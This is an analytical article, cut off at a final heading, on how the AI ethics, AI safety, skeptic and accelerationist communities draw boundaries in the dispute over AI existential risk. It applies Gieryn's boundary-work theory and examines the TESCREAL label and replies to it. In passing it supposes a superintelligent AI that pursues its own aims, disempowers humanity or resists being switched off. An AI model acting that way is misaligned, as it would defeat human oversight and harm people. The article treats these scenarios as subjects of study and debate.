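# Boundary-work and community sorting in public disputes over AI existential risk

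## The communities in the dispute and the idea of boundary-work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Specialists have argued since the 1960s about whether advanced artificial intelligence poses one. The argument has been very public since 2023, with company executives, computer scientists, campaigners and investors taking part in newspapers, legislatures and social media. They disagree as sharply about who has the standing to judge the risk as about how large it is. Sociologists call a public dispute over such standing a credibility contest, in which rival groups each claim the authority to say what is true.

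Four loosely bounded communities take part in the dispute. The AI ethics community studies the harms of AI systems already in use, including bias, surveillance, poor labour conditions and lack of accountability. The AI safety community works on preventing loss of control and catastrophe from more advanced systems. Skeptics doubt that AI poses an existential risk, or that it will become as capable as others predict. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and think most restraint is harmful.

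The quarrel between the ethics and safety communities reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers who also work on the risks of AI. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculation while the industry was already doing harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the two sides as "two overlapping communities", which cautions against treating them as entirely separate.

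### What each community fears and wants

The safety community's starkest fear is that a machine far more capable than people would pursue its own aims and destroy humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. The central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match human interests. Kaste (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, relayed the complaint that the machine learning methods behind products such as ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI would repeatedly improve itself. Vernor Vinge popularised it in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up in a 2014 book.

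The best-established organisation devoted to this fear is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He is no longer typical, because most people who now give such warnings work in AI companies, universities, or both, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI because he thought its leaders took the dangers too lightly and then co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Much of the community's money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

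Outsiders underestimate how hard it is to say which beliefs members of the AI safety community share. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted to find out which views were consensus, contested or fringe. The literature could not settle this because many of the opinions circulated only in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces".

The AI ethics community grew out of research on how automated systems affect the people they classify, watch and rank. In a well-known early study from 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The community includes computer scientists, linguists, sociologists, lawyers and civil-rights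 advocates, and its institutions include the AI Now Institute in New York and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Members generally want governments to regulate present uses of AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit them with some influence on the European Union's AI Act.

Many of them deeply distrust AI companies, and they most often point to Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru was co-leading the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell at the time. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, Gebru had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-predicting systems on which Google's products increasingly relied. It covered the energy used in training, the prejudices that models absorb from huge collections of text, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google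 employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions, including an account of who had reviewed the paper and how, and offered to agree on a leaving date if the company refused. Google replied that it accepted the resignation, effective immediately. Gebru denies having resigned and says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and didn't meet the company's standard for publication. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell too, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. People in the field took this to show that a company that pays for research on the harms of its own product can also stop that research. A year after leaving, Gebru founded DAIR with money from foundations. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the acronym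 TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. The episode also helps explain why AI executives' warnings of extinction met such a cold reception. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in Nature, complained that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation.

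Skeptics have no comparable institute or founding text. The most prominent is probably Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has long thought their fears of extinction exaggerated, as eNCA notes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are skeptical for a different reason. They treat AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, as those of electricity did, because institutions take a long time to change. Many AI ethics researchers are also skeptics because they see little reason to think that today's systems lead to superhuman ones.

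Accelerationists are easier to find. Their outlook comes from the libertarian side of Silicon Valley, and some have called themselves "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, since about 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best known. The AFP guide also lists David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar; Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator and argues that safety rules would crush small companies; and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will bring enormous benefits, so delaying it would mean more deaths and less wealth. The AFP writer points out that they also make their fortunes from AI. Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that support friendly lawmakers of both American parties, and Anthropic now leads an effort to match that spending from the other side.

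### How well the categories hold

The most systematic comparison so far is by Oldenburg and Papyshev, who study what sociologists call imaginaries, or shared visions of the future that shape what institutions fund and regulate. They chose one manifesto-like text for each of three groups (existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and "critical AI scholars", roughly the AI ethics community) and analyzed each text using the same four sets of questions.

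| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligent AI with the wrong aims disempowers or kills everyone | Technology and markets bring growth and abundance without limit | Marginalised communities help to shape technology and may refuse it |
| Social order | A few powerful actors gain for a short time, then all of humanity loses | Builders and entrepreneurs create progress; regulators and critics obstruct it | Communities share in authorship, decisions and pay |
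| Science and technology | A source of great progress that can pass out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | Political tools whose worth depends on who uses them and how |
| Room for human action | A narrow window for an international "off switch" | Markets find the way if governments stay out of it | Grassroots organising can alter a course that otherwise deepens inequality |

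Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, whether that is a global halt, free markets or community control. This reading is convincing for MIRI and Andreessen but strained for DAIR, whose text treats refusing to build as a real option. And if "this will go on unless somebody acts" counts as determinism, then most political writing is deterministic. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use only one text per group, which cannot show how much a group's members vary, and MIRI is near the extreme of the community it represents. They describe their work as a snapshot, leave a full taxonomy to others, and have no category for skeptics.

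Journalists explaining the field in September 2026 also disagreed about how to divide it. The AFP guide of 15 September had "doomers" (a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may cause human extinction), accelerationists, and a cautious middle of large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It had no AI ethics camp, and it placed LeCun with the accelerationists, although doubting a danger is different from wanting more speed. Eleven days later, in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, McQue (2026) rejected the picture of two opposing sides and described a range of competing voices instead. The portraits at the top began with Gebru, whose community the AFP guide had left out, and also included Amodei, Sacks, Hinton, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the populist strategist Steve Bannon.

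Earlier guides divided the communities differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) put people with far-future fears in one faction and people alarmed by chatbots and deepfake videos in another, which is close to the split between safety and ethics. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted "at least three extremes". ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) warned that the groups were fluid and that insiders sometimes disagreed on basic definitions.

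These schemes are hardest to apply to individuals. Amodei warns of catastrophe while running one of the companies building the technology, and critics call him a hypocrite for it. Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause and then started an AI company. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen gives the example of Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, who ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen also discloses working for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major participant in the dispute, so even the people who devise these schemes have a place in them. Many researchers work on medical imaging, translation or chips and belong to no particular camp, and a writer for Quartz complained that the certainty of the loudest camps drowns them out.

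The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted. The term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each speaker uses to mean something different. Sociologists call a term that different groups can share in this way a boundary object.

The four communities are therefore best treated as positions that people occupy, sometimes two at once and sometimes for a few years. The boundaries between them are best treated as lines that the participants draw and redraw, which is the process Gieryn's theory of boundary-work describes.

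### Gieryn's theory and its historical cases

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn developed the idea of boundary-work in response to the old problem of how to distinguish science from everything else. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning and observation as the test. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the requirement that evidence could in principle refute a theory. Robert Merton, a sociologist, pointed to scientists' norms, such as disinterestedness and organised skepticism. No test has won general acceptance, and Gordin, in *The Demarcation Problem*, expects that none will and that disputes over pseudoscience will therefore continue. Yet people draw the line every day, as Gieryn (1983) observed in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

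Gieryn asked how scientists describe science in public and what they gain when the description succeeds, setting aside the question of what science really is. He defined boundary-work as attributing selected qualities to science (to its practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation) to mark some other activity as non-science. He expected the idea to apply more widely, since artists, physicians and rival schools within one science do the same thing. Applied to AI, boundary-work means attributing qualities to one's own group or to others to mark who counts as a credible authority.

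His main case is John Tyndall, who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to both the public and scientists. Scientific posts and laboratories were scarce in Victorian Britain, and two groups stood in the way of more. The first was the clergy, who had authority over explanations of nature and power over schools and universities. When a cattle plague or a cholera epidemic struck, the government asked the Anglican church for a national day of prayer, and when the young Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment that would compare death rates at one hospital before and after the nation prayed for its patients, but it was never run. The second group was engineers and craftsmen. Many Britons believed that these men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science,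 which gave the public little reason to fund it.

When arguing against the clergy, Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, unemotional and deferring to no authority but the facts. When arguing against the engineers, he described it as theoretical, a search for hidden causes, and a noble part of culture that needs no practical justification. He said that mechanics, unlike scientists, wanted money rather than knowledge. Brewers, he said, had learned from long experience which conditions produce good beer, but they didn't know why those conditions worked and couldn't explain why a batch went sour.

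These two portraits don't fit together very well because, Gieryn argues, Tyndall made each for a different opponent. Usefulness distinguished science from religion but not from engineering, which was also useful. Stressing it also invited the reply, which the prime minister William Gladstone often gave, that industrialists could pay for research that profited them. Both portraits were true, since science is both empirical and theoretical, both practical and pure, and Tyndall could choose whichever description served him. In Gieryn's terms, "strains" within science make several descriptions available and "interests" guide the choice among them. Tyndall's campaign may have worked. By 1914 British public spending on civil science had reached 2 million pounds, or 3.6 per cent of all civil expenditure, though Gieryn cannot separate Tyndall's influence from other changes in those decades.

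In the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty, so a trained person can judge character by feeling the bumps on the skull. The anatomists of the city's medical school rejected them. They accused George Combe, the leading Edinburgh phrenologist, of putting a religious and political mission ahead of dispassionate inquiry, and said the theory was too vague to test. Combe had predicted that the cerebellum would be larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton tested this and found it larger in women, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The two sides also disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Hamilton asked Combe to name one practical anatomist who would stake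 a reputation on it. Combe said that the experts had already made up their minds, compared himself to Galileo, and told audiences to observe nature for themselves.

Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely took up phrenological questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Some phrenological ideas entered respectable science through physiological psychology, but the phrenologists stayed outside. This matters for later disputes because it shows that a community can adopt a claim and still exclude the people who made it.

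Gieryn's last case was a dispute still current when he wrote. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons using published American research, and the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded in a report that universities produce basic knowledge, not recipes for hardware. Its members said that military technology was leaking through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, so the government should leave open university research alone. This defense relied on a firm line between basic and applied research. When they asked for better funding, however, they blurred that line by stressing how much American technology depends on basic science.

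### Three uses of a boundary

Gieryn drew three purposes of boundary-work from these cases: expanding a group's authority into territory that others claim, as Tyndall did; expelling rivals from within the group by calling them "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur", as the anatomists did; and protecting the group's autonomy by blaming outsiders, as the Academy's panel did. People in the AI dispute have done all three.

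MIRI's *The Problem* is an attempt at expansion. In a passage quoted by Oldenburg and Papyshev, it accuses AI laboratories and researchers of failing to tackle the danger in "an effective and serious way". The engineers who build AI systems believe that they should decide how fast and how carefully to build them. The contrast between serious and unserious people supports the claim that MIRI, a small outside institute, and the international bodies it hopes for should decide this instead.

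In 2023, some journalists called the division between AI safety and AI ethics a "schism". Bender, Gebru's co-author, objected to the word in a blog post that OODA Loop republished, and her objection is an example of expulsion. A schism divides people who once formed a single body, and Bender called that picture ahistorical. She described one group as having fears "inspired by fantasies" of all-powerful machines and the other as addressing harms that are actually happening. On her account, the safety researchers were never colleagues within the same field.

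Andreessen's writing protects autonomy, though it doesn't fit Gieryn's account exactly. According to the Fortune writer, he argued that regulation could produce "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", dismissed rules about bias and hate speech as "niche morality", and urged everyone to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". The Academy's panel wanted to keep scientists from being blamed for what others did with their knowledge, whereas Andreessen mostly denies that there is anything to blame them for and treats the people who would slow AI down as the ones doing harm. But the practical aim of both is to leave decisions about the work to the people who do it.

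### From words to separation

The boundary-work described so far is talk, which does not by itself keep anyone out of a job or a journal. *The Study of Boundaries in the Social Sciences* (Lamont and Molnár, 2002) distinguishes symbolic boundaries from social ones. Symbolic boundaries are distinctions that people draw in speech or thought, lines that "include and define some people, groups and things while excluding others" (Lamont, Pendergrass and Pachucki, *Symbolic Boundaries*). Social boundaries appear as unequal access to money, posts and opportunities, and as stable patterns of who associates with whom. Lamont and Molnár treat both as equally real. They hold that a symbolic boundary is necessary for a social one but not sufficient, because it begins to constrain people only when it is widely agreed on.

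When accelerationists call the safety community a doomsday "cult", they draw a symbolic boundary. It would become a social boundary if editors, funders and hiring committees shared that judgement and acted on it, as their counterparts in Edinburgh did with Combe. Symbolic boundaries don't always become social ones. Lamont and Molnár report a study of the security industry in Toronto in which familiarity with high culture went with social class, but people did not use it to manage class relations at work. People may hold strong views about a rival group and still work alongside its members without much friction.

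Community sorting is the process by which people who think alike come to share venues, employers, co-authors and platforms. Network researchers measure the result as homophily, the share of network ties that join people of the same category. High homophily can arise in at least three ways, and researchers cannot tell which from the figure alone.

People may choose like-minded company, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI over its attitude to danger and set up a company with others who shared his concern. Others may shut them out, as Edinburgh's institutions shut out Combe. Or people may already be together for some other reason and grow alike by influencing one another. For example, a young engineer may take a desk in a coworking space full of safety researchers because the rent is low, and come to share their views after two years of hearing their arguments over lunch.

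The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. Google says Gebru resigned, which would be sorting by choice, while Gebru says the company fired her for her research, which would be exclusion. A diagram of who works with whom would look the same in either case. Lamont and Molnár describe a further complication, drawn from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's work on French schools, which rewarded familiarity with the culture of the dominant class. Working-class children did badly, blamed themselves and dropped out or chose less prestigious courses. Bourdieu called this self-exclusion. It looks like a free choice but results from a boundary that somebody else drew. A researcher who never submits a paper to a rival community's conference because they expect contempt would be doing something similar, and there would be no rejection letter as evidence.

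Dates help somewhat to distinguish influence from choice or exclusion. If a person's opinions changed after they moved to a new employer or platform, influence is the more likely explanation. If they already held those opinions before the move, the explanation is choice or exclusion, and records of dismissals, refusals and withdrawn invitations can help to show which. Without such evidence, the fact that two communities hardly mix is compatible with hostility, indifference, or an ordinary division of labour between people who study different things.

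### What the analysis cannot show

Speakers can do boundary-work sincerely, even when they gain by calling their rivals unscientific. Gieryn wrote that no one could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of "bad faith", because science does have the qualities they claimed for it. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman holds a similar view of the AI dispute. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes him as saying that doomers and accelerationists alike "sincerely believe" in the courses of action they propose, though sincerity is hard to verify from outside.

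The same analysis has to apply to everyone, including the analysts. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three visions of AI and then recommend a fourth position, which they call pragmatic, against what they call "speculative dogmatism". This is also boundary-work, and it puts the analysts on the credible side. It would be just as one-sided to analyse how accelerationists talk about "cults" while taking Bender's word "fantasies" as plain description, or to analyse both but leave out MIRI's remark about people who are not serious.

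Whether a claim is true is a separate question from how people draw the boundaries of science. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) examined cold fusion and organic farming, among other disputes, and found no stable criteria that absolutely distinguish science from non-science. This finding concerns how science is defined and does not show that cold fusion works. Edinburgh's anatomists had reputations, posts and good relations with the Church to protect, and they used every one of the methods Gieryn describes to keep Combe out. But they were also right about phrenology, and Hamilton's findings on the cerebellum were evidence against it regardless of what he thought of Combe.

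## How opponents are named and grouped

The quickest way to draw a boundary is to name the people on the other side. Usually someone coins a word, often just for convenience, and others then apply it to people who differ in many ways and may never have thought of themselves as a group. Once the word is familiar, a critic can hold the whole group responsible for what one member did or wrote, because the name already links them. The people it describes can then reject the word, offer a better one, or adopt it, as the Quakers did in the seventeenth century with a nickname that a judge had used to mock them.

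A hostile label in the AI dispute can still be accurate. The people it groups together may share something that explains what they do, or they may only behave alike, just as patients with the same syndrome may or may not have the same underlying cause.

### The seven terms of TESCREAL

The most elaborate of these labels is TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all". Torres proposed it while writing a paper with Gebru. In late 2022 Gebru had suggested that they look at how eugenics, the programme of "improving" humanity by influencing heredity, had shaped the pursuit of AGI. Torres had spent about a decade among longtermists before turning against them. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public event in July 2023, the two explain that they kept getting stuck on lists as they drafted the paper, and that the acronym replaced these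 lists. They could hardly mention Nick Bostrom, for example, without adding that he was a transhumanist, had joined the Extropians in the 1990s, expected a technological "singularity", knew the leading modern Cosmist and had helped to found longtermism. Most of the dates below come from Globaia's guide to the finished paper.

| Term | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds and become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s |
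| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, given free markets and free individuals | The Extropy Institute of Max More and Tom Morrow, which closed in 2006 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring change too fast to comprehend | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005); Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now MIRI |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) |
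| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Oxford philosophers including Bostrom and William MacAskill; the word dates from 2017 |

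The seven ideologies overlap a good deal. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats the next three in the acronym as variations on it. Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, regards Cosmism as nearly a synonym for Extropianism and points out that without the C, the letters can be rearranged to spell REALEST.

Longtermism ties the bundle to AI through an expected-value calculation. Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, which makes 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then gain 10³⁰ lives in expectation, more than the "hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives" that Bostrom claimed. On these numbers, almost any contribution to making AGI safe outweighs anything a person could do for the 1.3 billion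 people now living in poverty.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after its main claims had begun to circulate. They ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary with the same title, lists their sources: writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on the money and connections between organisations, and historical research on eugenics and transhumanism.

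They divide eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton began the first in Victorian Britain. Its followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop people they judged unfit from having any, so change would take many generations. The second followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which in theory allows such "improvement" within one generation. Its supporters leave the choice to individuals, which is why they often call it "liberal" eugenics.

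Transhumanism connects eugenics to the later ideologies. Huxley, who wanted the human species to transcend itself, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres trace the later ideologies back to transhumanism through both ideas and people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

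Besides common ancestry, Gebru and Torres find a shared preoccupation with IQ and a shared promise of technological paradise, with apocalypse as the alternative. Some of their evidence about IQ is damning. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, but Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have too many children. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a scoring system in which a person's IQ earned points only if it was above 120. The system scored work on AI high and work on poverty or climate low.

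Gebru then turns from the ideologies to the companies. Goertzel popularised the term AGI, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, co-founded DeepMind. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two wealthy supporters of the movement, invested early in DeepMind. Musk and Altman, alarmed that Google had bought it, started OpenAI with others, and people who thought OpenAI was too careless left to start Anthropic. Anthropic later took a large investment from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who has since gone to prison for fraud. Gebru sees a cycle in which people warn of an apocalypse and then start a new company to prevent it.

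Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that a system that is supposed to do everything has no clear specification, so nobody can design tests to establish what people should and shouldn't use it for. Someone who builds a medical scanner, by contrast, knows what it is for and can test whether it does that safely. They add that such all-purpose systems need vast amounts of energy and more data than their makers can document, and that the harms fall mostly on people who are already badly off. They also argue that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies describe themselves as "AI safety" organisations while selling unsafe products. They urge researchers to "work on defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

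This is the best part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on Huxley. Safety researchers make much the same complaint when they say that nobody knows how to test a very capable general system before releasing it. One weakness of the argument is that a personal computer has no fixed purpose either, and regulators cope by certifying particular uses, such as flight control, rather than the machine itself. The obvious answer is that AI companies release their products for all uses at once.

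### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Gebru and Torres write that the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of ..." to them, and they accept that many people in the field don't know how close they are to such views. An earlier article by Torres, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), introduced the term "TESCREAL" to general readers. In it, Torres conceded that Microsoft and Google want profit and that not every "TESCREAList" holds the most radical views.

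It is less clear who counts as a TESCREAList. Early in the article, the word means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", a much weaker condition. In a later essay, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres requires a belief that humanity ought to create one or more posthuman species, excludes some effective altruists on that ground, and adds that Gebru may interpret the term differently. A nurse who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities that effective altruists recommend would be a TESCREAList if links are enough, but not under Torres's later definition if she doesn't believe humanity ought to create posthumans.

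In practice, the looser sense has often prevailed. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported that in May 2023 Gebru announced that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom prominently. Two months later, at the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Bengio had not been in the bundle before, and seemed to attribute his change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark. But Bengio could cite Bostrom on one danger without wanting to live in space as an uploaded mind.

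Other writers have added their own charges. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list, describes a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as a "TESCREAL donation". Morris's *What is TESCREALism?* adds the words "cult" and "crypto-authoritarian". *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, a post on a philosophy blog, sorts TESCREAL under neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy.

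### The replies

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied before the paper was published. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is himself a left-wing transhumanist; Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accused the critics of linking dissimilar people into a toxic network of Silicon Valley elites, which they considered typical of conspiracy theorists. They shared some of the criticism of those elites, but argued that each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing and that condemning them wholesale would leave the left with nothing to say about the future. They made the case again two years later in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast about the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

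Torres finds the conspiracy charge "risible", saying that the acronym describes which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's outlook and that Hughes and Sennesh had only a few social media posts to go on. Torres is mostly right, because a conspiracy theory needs secret coordination, and the evidence here consists of public essays, shared offices and announced donations. Still, the Truthdig article ends by warning that the ideologies "have infiltrated the highest echelons of power", and such wording makes the accusation unsurprising. The point about progressive wings is harder to dismiss, because Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a *libertarian* transhumanism, which allows for other kinds.

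Effective altruists disagreed about the Hughes and Sennesh article when they discussed it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The person who posted it thought it was too harsh on effective altruism. Another participant thought the talk of conspiracy theories was in bad faith, because the overlaps were obvious and support for "liberal eugenics" was common in these circles. A third conceded that utilitarian views, common in the movement, imply that killing people could be right if happier people replaced them. This person suggested that working on that problem would be more useful than getting upset about unfair treatment in the press.

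Brennan's essay, the most thorough reply, concedes that people on opposite sides of the AI debate share assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in elections. Brennan also grants that a word for the shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the argument, but objects that Torres goes from saying that these people argue from common premises to saying that each of them holds every belief on the list. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

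Brennan also disputes that the ideas lead to extreme conduct. Torres emphasizes Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than giving an unimaginably large number of people a speck in the eye. Moral philosophers routinely invent such cases to test where their principles fail, and hardly anyone acts on them. People who worry about AI also don't usually rely on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous populations, since most of them expect powerful AI within decades. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and a longtermist who took only that risk seriously ought to consider banning aeroplanes. Longtermists work on AI because they think it is more dangerous than climate change, so Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts.

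Torres has answered that the members of the bundle exaggerate their differences. The later essay imagines a wall map of ideologies on which the seven occupy separate spots up close but merge when seen from across the room. Torres then compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc. Both want superintelligent machines to colonise the universe, and both have said that they could accept the end of biological humanity in the right circumstances. They disagree about whether the machines must first share human values.

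Almost any two neighbouring groups look alike when described broadly enough, so whether to group them together depends on the question. A historian who asks where the goal of AGI came from should group them together, because people on both sides of the current dispute helped to set it. A legislator with a bill to halt the training of large models needs to separate them, because Yudkowsky would support the bill and Verdon would fight it.

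Torres concedes that it "isn't entirely inaccurate" to call the acronym a term of abuse, since it describes people whom its inventors consider racist, sexist and dangerous. A reader who commented on the essay asked why the existing word "transhumanism" was not enough, and suspected that only a new word could carry those accusations from the start. Another challenged the statement that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and guessed that the share was 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, though neither side cited a survey.

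### When the origin of an idea matters

A connection with eugenics is a serious charge because of what eugenicists did, but whether it counts against a claim about AI is a separate question. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is false merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and benzene does have a ring structure.

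Statistics is a closer parallel. Galton introduced correlation, Karl Pearson developed it, and both were committed eugenicists. DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped the field. Yet people who study bias in AI routinely use statistics, and no one thinks the error rates in Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis programs are wrong because Galton was a eugenicist.

The origin of an idea matters when people accept it on someone's word. If that person turns out to have had no good basis for it, they lose their reason for believing it, although the idea may be correct. Someone who fears AI only because Bostrom or Yudkowsky does should therefore care how those two came to fear it. The origin matters less to someone who has examined the argument independently. Hinton and Bengio came to the fear late and from outside, and Torres remembers how hard longtermists once found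 it to interest them in superintelligence at all. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion two decades before there were any Extropians.

An argument's origins also matter when it keeps an old assumption. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity by which to rank people, so it is reasonable to ask whether arguments about superintelligence do the same. One test is whether an argument still holds without that assumption. The scoring system that gave points for IQ fails this test. MIRI's argument mostly passes, because it requires only a machine that plans, persuades and invents better than people do, not a ranking of people.

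Finally, history is evidence about what people may do with power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) notes that the word literally means "good birth", which any parent might want, but that the history of eugenics includes forced sterilisation and mass extermination. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on LessWrong, uses that history to work out what an ideology of reproductive technology would have to avoid. Someone who finds contempt for the "unintelligent" among the funders of AI companies has good grounds for wanting those companies under public control, but that contempt is not evidence about whether a future AI system would resist being switched off.

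Gebru and Torres's central question is what drives the AGI race, and history is the right kind of evidence for answering it. Torres's encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, presents the framework as a study of the race's "root causes". Using that history to settle whether AI is dangerous is a fallacy. DAIR's list advises readers to "look under the hood" when someone mentions existential risk from AGI, which may tell them a lot about the speaker but not whether the speaker is right. Brennan makes the same mistake in the other direction by tracing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress", as if that refuted it.

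The association with eugenics persists. In *Disabling Intelligences*, an essay about a book of the same name, Quinn (2026) welcomes the book's account of the "legacies of eugenics" as a reality check on both AI hype and "doomerism".

### "Doomer", "decel" and e/acc

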